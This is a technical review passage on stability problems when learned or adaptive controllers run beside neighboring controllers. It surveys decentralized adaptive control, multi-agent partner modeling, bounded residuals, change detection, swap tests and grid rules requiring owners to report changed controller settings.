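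In simulation, the guarantee was of little practical use without communication. Narendra and colleagues coupled two unstable subsystems and had the first follow a wave with an amplitude of 5. When the controllers treated each other's signals as disturbances, the errors did not go to zero, and some runs became unstable. When each controller used the other's desired motion instead, the pair was stable, but the states overshot enormously before settling. The researchers then let each subsystem send its actual state whenever it strayed from its desired motion by more than a threshold.

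| Threshold | Messages in 100,000 steps (first, second) | Overshoot, first | Overshoot, second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always send) | 100,000 and 100,000 | 8.35 | 4.53 |
| 3 | 23 and 13 | 8.57 | 4.90 |
| 5 | 11 and 5 | 13.28 | 9.20 |
| 10 | 6 and 4 | 16.72 | 21.48 |
| Never send | 0 and 0 | 68.55 | 57.03 |

Without coupling, the overshoots were 5.12 and 2.80, so a few dozen messages, nearly all sent near the start, worked almost as well as constant communication. With six subsystems, the overshoot of the first was more than 1,000 without communication and 51 with 108 messages. The controllers can switch freely between actual and planned values because the same Lyapunov function works for both. Narendra assumes messages arrive instantly and without noise.

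Patre and Joshi, at NASA, extended the method to subsystems that cannot follow their original reference models, for example because a part has changed. Their controllers estimate the mismatch and adjust the reference model to suit the changed subsystem. In theory, the tracking errors still go to zero even if actuators stick, as long as each subsystem has at least one working actuator and certain matching conditions hold. In a simulation with two subsystems, one estimate left its safe range after about 6 seconds, which triggered a redesign of the reference model, and an actuator stuck at the 10-second mark.

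Adapting the reference model makes the shared knowledge harder to supply. A fixed reference model can go into every controller before operation begins, but an adapting one depends on estimates that only its own controller computes. The neighbors would presumably need updates while the system runs. If a company changed its machine's reference model without updating the neighboring controllers, those controllers would keep cancelling a motion that was no longer planned.

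Pagilla, Siraskar and Dwivedula (2005), in *A Decentralized Model Reference Adaptive Controller for Large-Scale Systems*, tested shared plans on a real machine that unwinds a continuous strip of material, runs it through a processing section and rewinds it. Motors in four sections affect each other through the strip's tension. At 1,000 feet per minute, the adaptive controllers' tension errors were about 75 percent smaller than those of carefully tuned conventional controllers.

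Besides sharing plans, the new controllers differed in using a detailed model of the machine. The coupling between sections was known in advance, and adaptation mainly had to handle unknown friction. Pagilla and colleagues did not report changing one section's controller while the others kept running.

### How much applies to neural adaptation modules

The proofs do not directly apply to learned adaptation modules. They start from an adaptive law chosen so that the Lyapunov function cannot increase, whereas supervised learning trains a module to reproduce extrinsics from a simulator. That training does not ensure that two modules on coupled machines will settle.

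Most of the proofs also assume that the unknown parameters enter the equations linearly. Tyukin and van Leeuwen relax this assumption in *Decentralized adaptation in interconnected uncertain systems with nonlinear parametrization*, but they still require the effect of a parameter error to have a predictable sign. Neural network weights generally violate this condition. For example, when two weights multiply each other, the sign of one determines whether raising the other increases or decreases the output.

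Some of the danger doesn't carry over to Kumar and colleagues' module either. The heater gains crept up because the adaptive law accumulated every past error. The module uses only the last half second of data and its weights are frozen, so it can't accumulate drift over months. Brito and McNamee's method is closer to the case Ioannou studied because it keeps changing its weights during operation.

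The joint-gain problem also applies to neural controllers, since it depends only on how strongly each controller responds to its error. Two frozen residuals can be unstable together even if each is stable alone. With adaptation modules, each one's extrinsics may also respond to the other's latest change, as the gain estimates did in the heater example.

Engineers could still borrow the idea of sharing plans by giving the module its neighbor's intended motion as an extra input. The module might then learn to attribute part of a disturbance to the neighbor instead of the load, but the stability guarantee would not carry over.

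### Learning how a partner changes

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning call this problem nonstationarity. Whenever a neighbor learns, the learner's effective plant changes and its stored experience becomes outdated. Standard convergence proofs for a single learner, however, assume fixed transition probabilities.

One response is to learn the rule by which the partner changes. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) developed a method called LILI in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*. It divides time into repeated interactions and assumes that the partner keeps one strategy throughout each. The partner's next strategy depends on its current strategy $z^n$ and on what happened in the interaction, $\tau^n$:

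$$z^{n+1} \sim f(z^n, \tau^n)$$

The robot observes neither $z$ nor $f$. An encoder network maps the previous interaction to a short vector that represents the partner's next strategy. Training adjusts the encoder so that a second network can predict the states and rewards of the next interaction from the vector. The policy takes the vector as an input, much as the policy in rapid motor adaptation takes extrinsics.

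LILI trains the policy to maximize reward over many interactions, so the policy can learn to influence the partner. It may accept a worse result now if that leads the partner to choose a strategy that suits the policy better next time. In an air-hockey task, a robot learned to block shots from an opponent that changed its aim in response to earlier blocks.

LILI assumes that the rule $f$ stays the same. Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022) dropped this assumption in *RILI*, because people respond to a robot differently and their responses may change over time. Their robot trains with a set of partners and predicts the current partner's behavior from earlier states, actions and rewards. With a new partner, it starts from behaviors that worked with earlier partners. *RILI* did better than the methods it was compared with in simulation and when people built towers with a robot.

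In *RILI*'s tests, the partner had a 1 percent chance of switching to a different way of responding after each interaction. Switches were therefore 100 interactions apart on average, so the time the robot spends adjusting after each one has little effect on its average score. At this rate, the robot needs many interactions to experience a variety of switches, since 3,000 interactions contain only about 30. It also has no evidence of a switch until it has completed at least one interaction with the changed partner.

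Neighboring controllers rarely meet these conditions. A voltage regulator has no natural breaks between interactions, and its neighbor may adapt continuously. If both used LILI, each would be trying to learn a rule $f$ that changed as the other trained.

A policy trained to influence its neighbor, like LILI's, encodes and depends on how the neighbor responds to its actions, whereas an ordinary residual may encode the neighbor's current settings. If a software update made the neighbor adapt more slowly or stop adapting, the policy might keep accepting worse results to bring about a change that never came.

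## How can the dependence be reduced or tested for?

A correction becomes less dependent on one neighboring controller if it receives information about that neighbor or trains alongside many different ones. Limiting the correction's size reduces the damage when it is wrong. Test signals and swap tests can reveal a lost stability margin that ordinary monitoring misses, and operators can learn through notification rules that a neighbor has changed. Researchers have tried most of these methods, but mainly with physical faults and game partners, and rarely with a retuned neighboring controller.

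### Telling the correction about the neighbor

The most direct remedy is to measure the neighbor's state or have the neighbor send it, as Neural-Swarm's drones did with relative positions and Narendra's controllers did with desired motions. This helps most when an error is obvious but its cause is hard to trace. In the heater example, a learner that knew the neighbor's setting could tell whether a weak response came from the neighbor or from its own heater.

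The extra input requires a sensor or a communication link, and the correction then depends on it. The input also helps little unless it varied in training, because a network trained beside only one neighbor has no data on other values. The neighbor's present output may not indicate how it will react next, as with the solar farm that had switched to constant output.

If nobody reports the neighbor's settings, a learner may be able to infer them from the neighbor's actions. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) does this in a version of Overcooked, a game in which two players share a kitchen. A network compresses recordings of many artificial players into short vectors, which a clustering algorithm groups into strategy types. The network can also predict what a player of each type will do next. The policy then trains with generated partners of every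 type and receives the partner's type as an input.

With a new partner, the policy has to work out the type during the game. It uses the fixed-share algorithm, which Herbster and Warmuth published in 1998. Each of the $K$ types has a weight $w_c$, starting at $1/K$, and the policy plays as if the partner belonged to the type with the largest weight. Once the partner has acted, the algorithm computes a loss for each type, which is large if that type made the action $a$ seem unlikely:

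$$\ell_c = -\log p_c(a)$$

It then shrinks the weights of the types that predicted badly, and rescales them to add up to 1:

$$\tilde{w}_c = \frac{w_c\, e^{-\eta \ell_c}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{-\eta \ell_j}}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how strongly each action counts. Finally, every type gives up a fraction $\alpha$ of its weight, and the algorithm shares the total equally:

$$w_c \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)\,\tilde{w}_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

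The sharing step lets the policy detect a change in the partner's type. Suppose there are two types, $\eta$ is 1, and every action is four times as likely under the partner's true type as under the other. After 50 actions without sharing, the wrong type's weight is smaller by a factor of $4^{50}$. If a partner of that type then takes over, the two weights take another 50 actions to become equal. With $\alpha = 0.01$, no weight can fall below 0.5 percent, and the new type takes the lead after four actions. However, four atypical actions by an unchanged partner would also put the wrong type in the lead.

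In one experiment, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through each game. The version without sharing failed to update its estimate and scored lower in the second half. This is a swap test of a frozen policy, though the part swapped was a player in a game, not a controller on a machine.

The full method also scored highest with unfamiliar artificial partners in three of four kitchens. In the open kitchen, it averaged 842 points after training on the most varied population of players, compared with 574 for an earlier method that also generated its training partners and 470 for a policy trained directly with the population. In the fourth kitchen, where each player can do only part of the job, the directly trained policy scored 79 points and the full method scored 57. In a study with 119 people, the full method had significantly higher team scores than the other two methods.

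The algorithm has a proven bound on how much its total loss can exceed that of the best sequence of types, if the type does not change too often. But that loss measures how well the algorithm predicts the partner's actions, so the bound does not guarantee a good team score. The policy also works only with partners that resemble some type in its training data.

The inference would be harder with neighboring machines, because an inverter measures only the voltage that its neighbor helps produce, while a player in Overcooked can watch the other player's actions. If the inference did work, a log of the weights would show roughly when the neighbor changed, even if nobody had announced the change.

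### Varying the neighbor in training

A simulator can draw the neighbor's gain, delay and on/off state at random for each training run, as it already does with friction and payload. In *COACT*, a humanoid trained with fairly modest variation of this kind tolerated partners outside its trained range. This randomization protects against unannounced changes if the ranges are wide enough, but it doesn't help trace a fault.

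Training with random faults can also reduce performance. In *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, a policy trained this way earned 31 percent less reward than an ordinary policy when a simulated running robot had stiff joints, even though the training had included equally stiff joints. On a simulated humanoid, this training increased the average reward under all three types of fault.

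### Limiting the correction

Limiting the size of a correction can stop the errors in an unstable system from growing, though the system will still work badly. In the heater example with the neighbor off, everything the residual adds is overshoot, so without a limit the swings grow. If the residual can add at most 0.1 per step, the overshoot is also at most 0.1 degrees, and the room swings between 0.1 degrees too warm and 0.1 degrees too cold for as long as the neighbor stays off.

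The limit slows the controller when the neighbor is on, so removing a 1-degree error takes six steps instead of one. The nominal controller alone would still have about 7 percent of the error left after six steps. Limiting how fast the correction can change has a similar trade-off, because a slow correction also responds late to real disturbances.

The gated residual for fault recovery limits both the size of the correction and when it acts. It adds a correction that keeps learning during operation to a frozen policy. Each component of the correction has a maximum size of 0.15, and a gain $g$ scales the total:

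$$g_{t+1} = \begin{cases} (1-\lambda)\,g_t + \beta & \text{if recent reward is more than } \delta \text{ below its best} \\ (1-\lambda)\,g_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\beta$ is a fixed increase and $\lambda$ is the rate of decay. The gain therefore fades to zero while the robot performs well and rises only when reward has been low for some time. Another gate blocks any correction that opposes the frozen policy's command when all joints are taken together.

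The table shows average reward over 30 runs per fault. The fault-identifying policy had trained on these faults and estimates which one is present.

| Body and fault | Frozen policy | Fault-identifying policy | Gated residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, weak motors | 3,612 | 7,548 | 7,239 |
| Running robot, stiff joints | 5,093 | 8,810 | 7,502 |
| Running robot, high friction | 11,958 | 11,738 | 19,517 |
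| Four-legged body, weak motors | 4,542 | 3,128 | 5,622 |
| Four-legged body, stiff joints | 3,816 | 3,376 | 4,728 |
| Four-legged body, high friction | 3,796 | 2,207 | 4,551 |

The gated residual improved on the frozen policy in every row, although the results varied a lot between runs. The specially trained policy did better than the gated residual when it could identify the fault reliably, by 17 percent with stiff joints on the running robot. Under some of the most severe faults on the four-legged body and a humanoid, the gated residual did worse than the frozen policy.

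These gates might miss a correction that depends on a neighbor. The reward gate responds only after performance has dropped, so it would not detect a neighbor being retuned while the plant is at rest. The direction gate would let the harmful heater correction through, because that correction pushes in the same direction as the nominal controller, but too hard. It could also block useful corrections, such as the residual torques on Jeon and colleagues' humanoid, which opposed the planner's torques when a foot landed.

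The method also lets engineers train a correction into a fixed add-on if the average squared correction stays high, which frees the adaptive part for new faults. Monitoring that average can help detect changes that adaptation hides. But if the lasting "fault" is really a neighbor's new setting, the add-on becomes another frozen residual that will be wrong when someone restores the old setting. This last point is an inference, since the experiments involved only physical faults.

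Some limits on residuals apply only during training. Dodeja and colleagues use an uncertainty threshold to confine early corrections, but it shrinks to zero as training goes on, so the finished residual acts everywhere. They compare their approach with Policy Decorator, which bounds the size of the residual's actions. For a residual that will run beside other people's controllers, a bound that stays in place after training is safer.

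A bound reduces the harm from any change in a neighbor, whether or not the change is announced. But it can also make the change harder to notice, because a swing of 0.1 degrees is easier to overlook than a growing one.

### Adjusting to a known change

If an operator knows how a neighbor has changed, it may be possible to calculate a better policy before collecting any new data. Shi and colleagues do this in *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity*. Let $\theta$ be the weights of the learner's policy, $\kappa$ the neighbor's behavior and $J(\theta; \kappa)$ the expected return. For a small change $\Delta\kappa$ in the neighbor, the new best weights are approximately

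$$\theta_{\text{new}} \approx \theta_{\text{old}} + S\,\Delta\kappa, \qquad S = -H^{-1}M$$

The policy sensitivity $S$ measures how far the best weights move per unit change in the neighbor. It depends on two second derivatives of the return. $H$, the curvature with respect to the weights, measures how quickly the return falls as the weights move away from the best ones. $M$ measures how much a change in the neighbor changes the slope of the return at the old weights, so that they are no longer the best.

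The formula follows because the slope of the return is zero at the best weights. If the neighbor changes by $\Delta\kappa$, the slope at the old weights becomes about $M\Delta\kappa$. Moving the weights by $\Delta\theta$ changes the slope by $H\Delta\theta$. The slope returns to zero when these two terms cancel, which gives $\Delta\theta = -H^{-1}M\Delta\kappa$.

The heater example has only one weight, the learner's gain $k$. The return is minus the squared error that remains one step after a 1-degree error, and $\kappa$ is the neighbor's gain $K$. At $K = 10$, the best $k$ is 2.39, $H$ is −0.35 and $M$ is 0.0106, so $S$ is 0.030. The next table compares keeping the old $k$ with using the formula.

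| Neighbor's new gain | Best gain | Gain from the formula | Error factor, old gain | Error factor, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.92 | 2.18 | −0.24 | −0.13 |
| 1 | 1.47 | 2.12 | −0.63 | −0.44 |
| 0 (off) | 1.00 | 2.09 | −1.39 | −1.09 |

The formula nearly halves the overshoot when the neighbor's gain drops from 10 to 3. It helps less when the gain drops to 1, and the heaters are still unstable when the neighbor is off. A linear prediction is accurate only for small changes, and switching a controller off is a large change.

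Shi and colleagues tested the method on a pursuit-evasion game. The learner moves two attackers on a grid. One secretly holds a key and tries to reach the far side, while a defender tries to stop it. The parameter $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the defender relies on its belief about which attacker has the key. Changing $\kappa$ changes only the defender's policy.

Calculating $H$ and $M$ exactly requires following each change's effects through the rest of the game. To save computation, the method follows them for only a chosen number of steps. On a 6 × 6 grid small enough for exact calculation, the errors shrank as the number of steps grew, reaching about 0.1% in the practical version.

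In six tests on a 20 × 20 grid, Shi and colleagues changed $\kappa$ by 0.2 to 0.6 and followed the effects for just one step. Before retraining, the adjusted policy's average return was 0.21 to 0.66 higher than the old policy's. With retraining, the advantage lasted in several tests and gradually narrowed in others.

The method requires the old and new values of $\kappa$, or a way to identify them, so by itself it does not help with an unannounced change. It also requires a model of how the effective plant responds to the learner's actions and how that response depends on $\kappa$. A company that retunes its own two controllers might have all of this, but the owner of one inverter on a shared line usually would not.

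Large networks are a further difficulty. A residual with 10,000 weights has an $H$ with 100 million entries. Many networks also have combinations of weights that barely affect the output, which makes $H$ hard or impossible to invert. In such cases, retraining the residual with a simulation of the new neighbor may be simpler.

### Detecting an unannounced change

Prediction error is often a better warning than reward, because it can rise as soon as the plant responds differently, even if the controller still does its job. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, monitored the prediction error of a simulated walking robot that had learned a model of its own motion. The detector uses a statistical test called CUSUM, which adds up small excesses until they amount to convincing evidence:

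$$C_t = \max(0,\ C_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5)$$

Here $z_t$ is how far the latest prediction error lies above its recent average, in standard deviations. The alarm goes off when $C_t$ exceeds 8. If the error jumps by 3 standard deviations, each reading adds 2.5 to $C_t$ and the fourth triggers the alarm. An excess that stays below half a standard deviation never accumulates.

When Yang doubled gravity, the alarm went off within 200 to 1,000 simulation frames in all three runs, with no earlier false alarms. But each run had only about 40,000 frames, or some 400 readings, before the change, which is little evidence of how often the detector would raise false alarms on a machine that runs all year.

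The recent average follows the readings, which prevents false alarms while the robot is still learning. But the average can absorb a slow change before it triggers an alarm. A neighbor that adapts gradually could therefore escape detection, though Yang tested only sudden changes in physics.

Rewards gave a weaker signal in Saberi Khomami and Vassileva's experiments. Besides reassigning the colors, they changed which landmark earned the reward, and this visibly reduced the agents' scores. A detector applied to the raw returns still missed the change in two of three runs and detected it 18,424 episodes late in the third.

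After an alarm, an agent that is still learning can either keep its old data or discard it. Yang's robot discarded all but the latest 10,000 of about 150,000 stored transitions. After gravity doubled, its average return in the later part of the run was 459, compared with 256 for a robot that kept everything. When gravity rose by only half, the robot that kept its data did better, recovering to about 900, while the one that discarded data leveled off at about 716. The same choice arises for a residual policy that keeps training after a neighboring controller is updated.

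Prediction error cannot reveal a change while the plant is at rest, because there is no motion to predict. Adding a small test signal can make the change detectable. *DynaMark* (2025) describes this method for machine tools, where engineers call the signal a watermark. The controller adds a random signal to its command, and a detector checks whether the machine responds as expected from its known dynamics. A larger signal makes changes easier to detect but disturbs the work more, so *DynaMark* adjusts the signal's size during operation.

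*MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) applies a test signal to a simulated chemical plant whose controllers can hide faults. The plant is unstable without control, so the controllers have to stay on during the test. The test adds a random signal of plus or minus 0.2 to the purge gas setpoint. The researchers chose this setpoint because disturbing the reactor's temperature could cause a runaway reaction. In one test condition, the cooling-water temperature changes, and the controllers can handle this by moving a valve. The change doesn't affect the plant's dynamics, so a good detector should be able to distinguish it from a hidden fault.

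In the heater example, suppose the learner randomly adds +0.1 or −0.1 to its heater setting at each step, while drafts add noise of about 0.05 degrees. The learner can estimate the effective gain from the average response. Distinguishing a gain of 0.42 (neighbor at $K = 10$) from 0.68 ($K = 1$) with a margin of four standard errors takes about 60 steps. The test works even if the rooms are at their resting temperatures throughout, so it can reveal the loss of stability margin that the temperatures did not show. The signal changes the first room's temperature by less than a tenth of a degree. With a signal half as large, the test would take four times as long.

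The result shows only that the effective gain has changed. To tell whether the neighbor or the heater is responsible, the operator would also need the neighbor's output, or permission to inject a signal on the neighbor's side.

### A swap test

A test before deployment can find a dependence while changing the neighbor is still safe, especially in simulation. *When Can Phasor-Domain Device Models Be Trusted for Electromechanical Stability Analysis* (2026) provides a useful model for the measurements. To find out how a power converter responds, it injects small oscillating signals into the references for voltage and phase angle, one at a time, while the operating point stays fixed. A swap test can follow the same pattern:

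1. Freeze the policy's weights. Run it several times with the original neighbor to measure the normal spread of results.
2. Change one property of the neighbor, such as its gain, delay or output limit, or switch it off. Start close to the original value and move outward.
3. Let the plant settle at the same operating point as before. Add a small step to the learner's reference and, in a separate run, to the neighbor's.
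4. Record the error, how fast it decays, the size of the correction, and the extrinsics if there are any.
5. Repeat the run with the nominal controller alone. If there is an adaptation module, also repeat the run with the extrinsics held at their original values.
6. Restore the original neighbor and confirm that the original results return.

Each measurement can expose something the others miss.

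| Measurement | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Error after settling | A correction that is simply wrong for the new neighbor |
| Decay rate | A loss of stability margin, even if the final error is zero |
| Correction as a share of its limit | Reserve that the correction has used up |
| Extrinsics | A change that adaptation has absorbed |

With the heaters, a 0.1-degree step shows why the decay rate matters. Beside a neighbor with $K = 10$, the learned controller first overshoots by 0.016 degrees. Beside one with $K = 1$, it overshoots by 0.089 degrees, and the swings take about 20 steps to fade. The final error is zero in both cases. The nominal controller alone, beside the $K = 1$ neighbor, leaves an error of 0.032 degrees after the first step and doesn't overshoot, so the learned correction causes the swings. Tests of the complete system could not establish this.

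Running the test with fixed extrinsics separates the adaptation module's contribution from that of the policy's weights. If the robot copes only while the module is running, the operator should also test sudden changes, because the module needs time to respond.

Changing one property at a time keeps the number of runs manageable. Testing five properties at five values each, with ten repeats, takes 250 runs, whereas testing every combination would take 31,250. The shorter test can miss harmful combinations, such as a higher gain with a longer delay. The number of neighbors should be one of the properties tested, since Neural-Swarm's two-drone correction failed only when more drones were flying.

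Small steps only measure behavior around one operating point, so the test also needs runs with the neighbor at its maximum output and with heavier loads. The main practical obstacle is access, because the learner's owner may have no right to retune the neighbor, and the neighbor's manufacturer may not want to share a model.

### Rules about changed settings

Power grids already have rules that deal with part of this problem. The *NER 5.3.9 Process Guideline* (2025) sets out the procedure used by AEMO, Australia's electricity market operator. The owner of a generating plant must submit a proposed alteration for assessment if it could affect the plant's required performance, the strength of the grid or others' use of the network. Owners should report firmware updates even if they expect no such effect, because an update can change how a controller works internally. In those cases, AEMO and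 the network company typically require a test afterwards to confirm that performance has not changed. Owners need written approval before they change control settings.

AEMO's *NER change mechanisms for generating systems and integrated resource systems* (2025) gives examples of alterations, including changes to inverter and plant-controller settings. Owners make some of the alterations because the surrounding network has changed, so one alteration can lead to another.

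The North American rules leave more to regional planners. After the older wording in its standards caused confusion, the reliability organization NERC proposed the term "qualified change" for changes to existing facilities that require a study (Federal Register, 2022). NERC's draft *Implementation Guidance for FAC-002-4* (2022) suggests, as an example, any change in an inverter plant's control settings that alters its support for frequency or voltage. Each regional planning body publishes its own definition.

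Such rules should catch many changes that would otherwise go unannounced. A power plant that installed a residual policy would most likely have to go through the Australian process, because the residual would affect how the plant responds to the grid. New weights for an existing residual resemble a firmware update, so the same duty to report should apply. However, the guideline does not mention learned controllers.

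Adaptation is harder to fit into the guideline because nobody could approve each change to extrinsics that update ten times a second. The closest provision exempts automatic changes of control mode that AEMO and the network company have already accepted, such as a switch to running separately from the main grid. They could perhaps accept an adaptation module once, along with a range of allowed corrections. But engineers can study the behavior of an agreed control mode in advance, which is harder to do for a module that can produce a different correction for each new neighbor.

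Under the rules, an owner who changes a plant's settings informs AEMO and the network company but has no general duty to inform the owners of neighboring plants. A neighbor's learned correction may then be wrong even though nothing in the neighbor's own plant has changed, so the neighbor's owner has nothing to report. A study of the original change could catch the problem if it included an accurate model of the learned correction. AEMO requires plant owners to supply models, and it could run a swap test on them without experimenting on the real grid.

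The Australian process also doesn't cover small plants that are exempt from registration or large electricity users, though a separate clause may apply to those users. A warehouse that runs robots from two manufacturers could write a similar duty into its contracts, requiring each manufacturer to announce updates and allow time for a new swap test before the updates go live.
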